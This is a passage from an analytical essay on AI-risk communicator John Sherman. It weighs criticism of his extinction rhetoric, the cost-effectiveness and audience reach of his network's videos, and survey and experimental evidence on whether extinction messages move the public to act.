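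Sherman could say the same of his own work, since he wants frightened people to put pressure on companies and officials. That defence holds only if he gives them something lawful to do that they believe might work. But by the spring of 2026 he was telling people that catastrophe was likely within a few years and that little the movement had tried was working. A listener who believed both could quickly run out of lawful options that seemed worth trying. Choosing gentler words would not remove the despair in that message, which may be more dangerous than the anger.

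### Changing the words or dropping the claim

Sherman's critics want different things from him. Tan and Weiss-Blatt object both to the claim that extinction is close and to the language around it. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, complained after the attack that some of the public conversation about AI was irresponsible and had consequences, and thought the industry should do more to explain the benefits. Sherman can't satisfy critics who object to the claim itself without giving up his campaign. He shouldn't give it up if he has good grounds for thinking the danger is real, because people need to hear about a serious danger even if a few might react badly. OpenAI also has an obvious commercial interest in a more positive conversation.

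Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares Sherman's fears, makes a narrower request in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He asks everyone involved to stop calling people "murderers" or "evil", saying that the laboratories brought violence on themselves, or calling violence the "inevitable result" of not stopping the laboratories, even if they think such statements are accurate. Sherman's remark about the laboratories comes close to the last of these, even if it was only a prediction. His 2023 complaint about "tech dudes" who "toy with killing our children" is close to "child murderer", another phrase on Mowshowitz's list.

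PauseAI US already works under stricter rules. Its volunteers sign an agreement to be nonviolent and obey the law, and its organisers check protest signs and reject any that show blood or use figurative language that someone could take as a threat. Elmore says she expelled Kirchner and his co-founder Guido Reichstadter because they wanted to break the law. Her group still tells AI companies that they are putting the whole world at risk. Sherman could follow the same rules and keep every factual claim he makes and much of the anger.

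CAIS has since chosen a different kind of person for a similar post. On 8 June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) named Rochelle Nadhiri its Head of Public Engagement. She had run communications at Robinhood, a share-trading company, and managed a $50 million research fund at Meta. Her job is to turn safety research into stories for policymakers, journalists and technology workers as well as the general public. The announcement did not mention Sherman, so his dismissal may not have affected the choice. It also did not mention extinction, although a year earlier CAIS had let Sherman tell families that AI could slaughter them.

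## Whether his programmes reach people and whether extinction messages move them

When CAIS hired Sherman in May 2025, his YouTube channel had more than 150,000 subscribers, a large following for long interviews about human extinction. But a subscriber may never watch another episode, and Sherman's plan depends on people watching, believing him and then putting pressure on someone. There is far more evidence about whether people watch than about whether they believe him or act.

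### What the network spends

About a year ago, the public Sherman wants to mobilise was paying for very little of his work. Lindsay Langenhoven, The AI Risk Network's writer and editor, said on its Manifund appeal that the network cost about $50,000 a month to run and that new donations would go towards salaries and advertising. The network listed $198,728 in funding, enough for about four months. CAIS had given $160,000 of this, Louis Berman of PauseAI $25,000, and other private donors less than $14,000. The appeal doesn't date the CAIS money, so it is unclear whether it came before or after Sherman's dismissal.

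Another visitor noticed that the network's videos had "tons of views" but very few likes, and asked whether it had bought the views. Most channels this person followed had about 20 times as many likes for the same number of views. Langenhoven replied that engagement varies widely, that liking a video is optional, and that the network had recently put reach first, especially after its rebranding. She didn't say whether it had paid to promote the videos, but she had already listed advertising among the costs, so paid promotion is the most likely explanation. Paid promotion isn't dishonest, but someone who sees part of an episode because of an advertisement may be much less interested than someone who looked for it.

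### Counting the minutes

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels by what a donor gets for each dollar. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, which they calculate as follows:

views × video length × share watched × audience weight × fidelity weight × message weight

They divide the result by the channel's cost, including the value of unpaid work and subtracting the channel's earnings. The audience weight is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for viewers with more influence or resources. The fidelity weight compares a minute of the video with a minute by Robert Miles, a well-known maker of AI safety explainers. The message weight ranges from 1, for exactly what the evaluator wants people to hear, to -1, for the opposite. An evaluator who would much rather have viewers enter AI safety careers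 than demand a pause might therefore mark Sherman down for persuading them to demand one, which is his aim.

The audience weight also works against Sherman. Abramovitch rated Miles's audience highly partly because several people said his videos had led them into AI safety careers. Sherman isn't trying to recruit researchers. He wants to reach people like a retired nurse who calls her senator, but a viewer like that would add little to his score.

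In the comments on the post, Michael Dickens avoided the problem by leaving out all three weights. He ranked ten channels by views per dollar, and The AI Risk Network came sixth with 8 views per dollar. Miles's channel had 7, and Doom Debates, run by Sherman's co-host Liron Shapira, had 1. AI in Context, which had one big hit that cost about $126,000 to make, had 36. Short TikTok clips by Michaël Trazzi, who also makes longer videos about AI safety, ranked first with 217.

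Ranking by views favours short clips over hour-long interviews, so Dickens also calculated a combined score for each channel. This divided the channel's views per dollar and viewer-minutes per dollar by the group averages, then took the mean of the two ratios. The network scored 0.60 and was again sixth. Its 8 views per dollar were about a fifth of the group's average, so its viewer-minutes per dollar must have been almost exactly average. The length of Sherman's episodes therefore compensated for their low views, provided that people watched for as long as the calculation assumed.

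The number of viewer-minutes a dollar buys depends heavily on how much of each episode people watch. Suppose, for illustration, that a dollar buys 8 views of a 60-minute episode. If viewers watch 33% of it on average, as Abramovitch assumed for channels that sent him no data, the dollar buys about 158 viewer-minutes. Trazzi objected that people watched only 12% of the length of his own most-viewed podcasts. At that rate, the dollar buys about 58 viewer-minutes. In the extreme case where all eight views came from advertisements and lasted 15 seconds each, it buys two.

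Abramovitch replied that paid views are no problem for his method because a channel's costs already include advertising. He is right about the costs, but the method would still overstate viewing time if it credited someone who left after 15 seconds with a third of an hour-long episode. The question about likes therefore matters more than Langenhoven's answer suggested, and the network could settle it by publishing its watch times.

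Even accurate watch times would not show whether anyone changed their mind, because they also include minutes from viewers who already agreed with Sherman and viewers who still think he is wrong. Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, proposes instead counting what viewers do. His best example is a May 2025 video by the small channel Siliconversations, which was entirely about how to email a politician about AI in 17 seconds. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI had about 18 times as many views and, Trazzi believes, produced far fewer emails.

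Sherman could learn a lot from a count like this. At 8 views per dollar, $50,000 a month would buy 400,000 views. At a tenth of the Siliconversations rate of emails per view, that would produce 1,000 emails a month. A congressional office would notice that many emails if they came from one district, but probably not if they came from all over the world.

### Changing minds

There is some evidence that people who hear the extinction argument come to believe it. The Existential Risk Observatory tries to inform the public through newspapers and other media. Its founder wrote in the same comments that it surveys people about the items it places. The founder reported that, on average, 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and that the change lasted.

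*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied an event closer in format to one of Sherman's interviews. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes in March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after.

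After an hour's talk, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. This was an increase of only one step, because people chose from seven ranges. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

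The encouraging result for Sherman is the one for newcomers, the people he wants to reach. But these newcomers had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with "everyone dies" in its title. The study had no comparison group, the speaker helped write it, and people who have just heard a persuasive talk may feel they ought to give a higher number. The survey also had no question about whether people planned to do anything.

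Many people may already agree with Sherman that AI poses an extinction risk. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with the CAIS statement on extinction risk. In a 2023 YouGov poll of American voters, 70% agreed with it.

### Getting people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to Sherman. Philip Trippenbach, the Seismic Foundation strategist who later appeared on Sherman's show, and his co-authors tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make the person most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

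Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though 18-to-24-year-olds ranked it fourth. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, so Sherman might consider grandparents as well as parents.

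This method forces people to choose, so they can't call every message important, but it also makes the scores relative. The extinction messages could have come last and still persuaded some people. Nobody in the test had to sign or send anything, and people may be poor judges of what would move them. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

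The test also included only three messages about extinction, so one weak message could skew the result. A badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme. More importantly for Sherman, the test treated children and extinction as separate themes, while his most emotional appeals combine them by telling parents that AI could kill their children. Nobody has compared that message with one about chatbots or jobs.

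Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why an extinction-first message, one that opens with the claim that AI could kill everyone, should fail:

- People defend themselves against reminders of their own death by avoiding or rejecting the message.
- They underestimate exponential growth, so a warning that AI could improve very quickly seems unrealistic.
- They engage more with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

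These explanations are plausible, but the paper acknowledges that they come from research on other subjects and that it has no direct experiments on AI. It also has to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced both public opinion and policy. Its explanation is that people in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that is right, Sherman is at a disadvantage because he has no comparable AI disaster to point to, and better wording can only partly make up for that.

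Making the risk vivid can probably help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends vivid stories that show the danger in human terms and analogies that are easy to imagine. Sherman follows the first recommendation when he translates "humanity" into "your family".

One experiment came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes how Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

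The figure of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act, and the petition figure covers everyone in the trial, including those who read about water or jobs. But extinction came last in both studies, which used different methods in different countries, so the result is hard to dismiss. The trial also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which is some encouragement for Sherman, who has been trying to make people angry since 2023. But people were more likely to go from concern to action when the harm was arriving now rather than later.

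Sherman could afford to test his own message. Social Change Lab's funding proposal for message experiments in Britain and the United States, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, put the cost of the whole project at $52,750, roughly what The AI Risk Network spent in a month. One group could read a "Moms" pitch about extinction, another the consent argument without the dead children, and a third a warning about AI companions. All three could then see the same form for emailing a lawmaker.

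### Has the public stopped worrying?

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also cites the Seismic Foundation's survey of more than 10,000 people as showing that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while warnings about extinction increased. This would count heavily against Sherman's approach if it were right.

The published accounts of the survey don't support this. Seismic questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. One survey cannot show a two-year fall unless someone compares it with an earlier survey that asked similar people the same thing. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the announcement of the results, has no such comparison. The 67% figure in it is the share of parents who would worry if their child formed a romantic relationship with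 an AI.

That November, Trippenbach and his co-authors, two of whom work at Seismic, wrote that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls. In Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), a poll taken that August, 67% of Americans said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. The supposed collapse in concern should not count against Sherman unless the two original questions are found and they match.

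Respondents to the Seismic survey had more immediate worries. About 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about jobs, and they ranked AI itself well below war, climate change and unemployment. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a poll across rich and emerging economies in which AI ranked above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries as a concern. The two surveys covered different countries, so comparing them cannot show how much public concern about AI has risen, but it would be risky to assume that AI is still as minor an issue as it was in 2025.

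Another common charge against Sherman is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about present-day problems. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

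### What his guests told him

Some guests on Sherman's show think he opens with the wrong argument. Trippenbach suggested that fairness is a stronger appeal, and the technology journalist Jacob Ward told him that talking only about extinction alienates people.

Sherman has taken some of this advice in his programmes. The network's later version of the consent argument appeals to fairness, and *Unsafe Mode* was to start from everyday family worries. But he still opened with extinction when he made his case to Elena Schlossberg in May. He seems to have accepted that other subjects can get people interested, but not that he should leave extinction until later.

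Sherman has a reason to resist this approach. Trippenbach and his co-authors hope that anger about jobs or chatbots will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability laws, which could later help against larger dangers. They admit that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots. Parents who have won an age limit may well be satisfied with it, and a company could obey it and still try to build superintelligence. Somebody eventually has to tell these parents about the larger danger, though not necessarily at the start.

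### A resignation and a vote

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon published a resignation post that gave odds of human extinction, and it drew more than 110 million views. That makes it hard to argue that the public simply looks away from the subject. At the network's rate of 8 views per dollar, that many views would have cost almost $14 million, although glancing at a post takes much less commitment than starting to listen to a podcast.

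But Coxon was an insider, and quitting a job over a danger shows that a person takes it seriously. Sherman can't offer that evidence, despite his awards. The post may have spread because of its content or its author, and we can't tell which from the number of views. Still, its spread suggests that Sherman would reach more people by featuring departing insiders than by making the argument himself.

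On 3 November American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

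PauseAI's largest protest, in London that February, had drawn about 300 people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts it with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march, so the comparison favours the petition. The November votes are stronger evidence, because people used political power against the industry that Sherman wants to restrain.

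They also show people doing so for reasons that have little to do with him. A town that votes down a data centre to protect its water has no reason to object when the company builds it in the next state, where it can train the same model.
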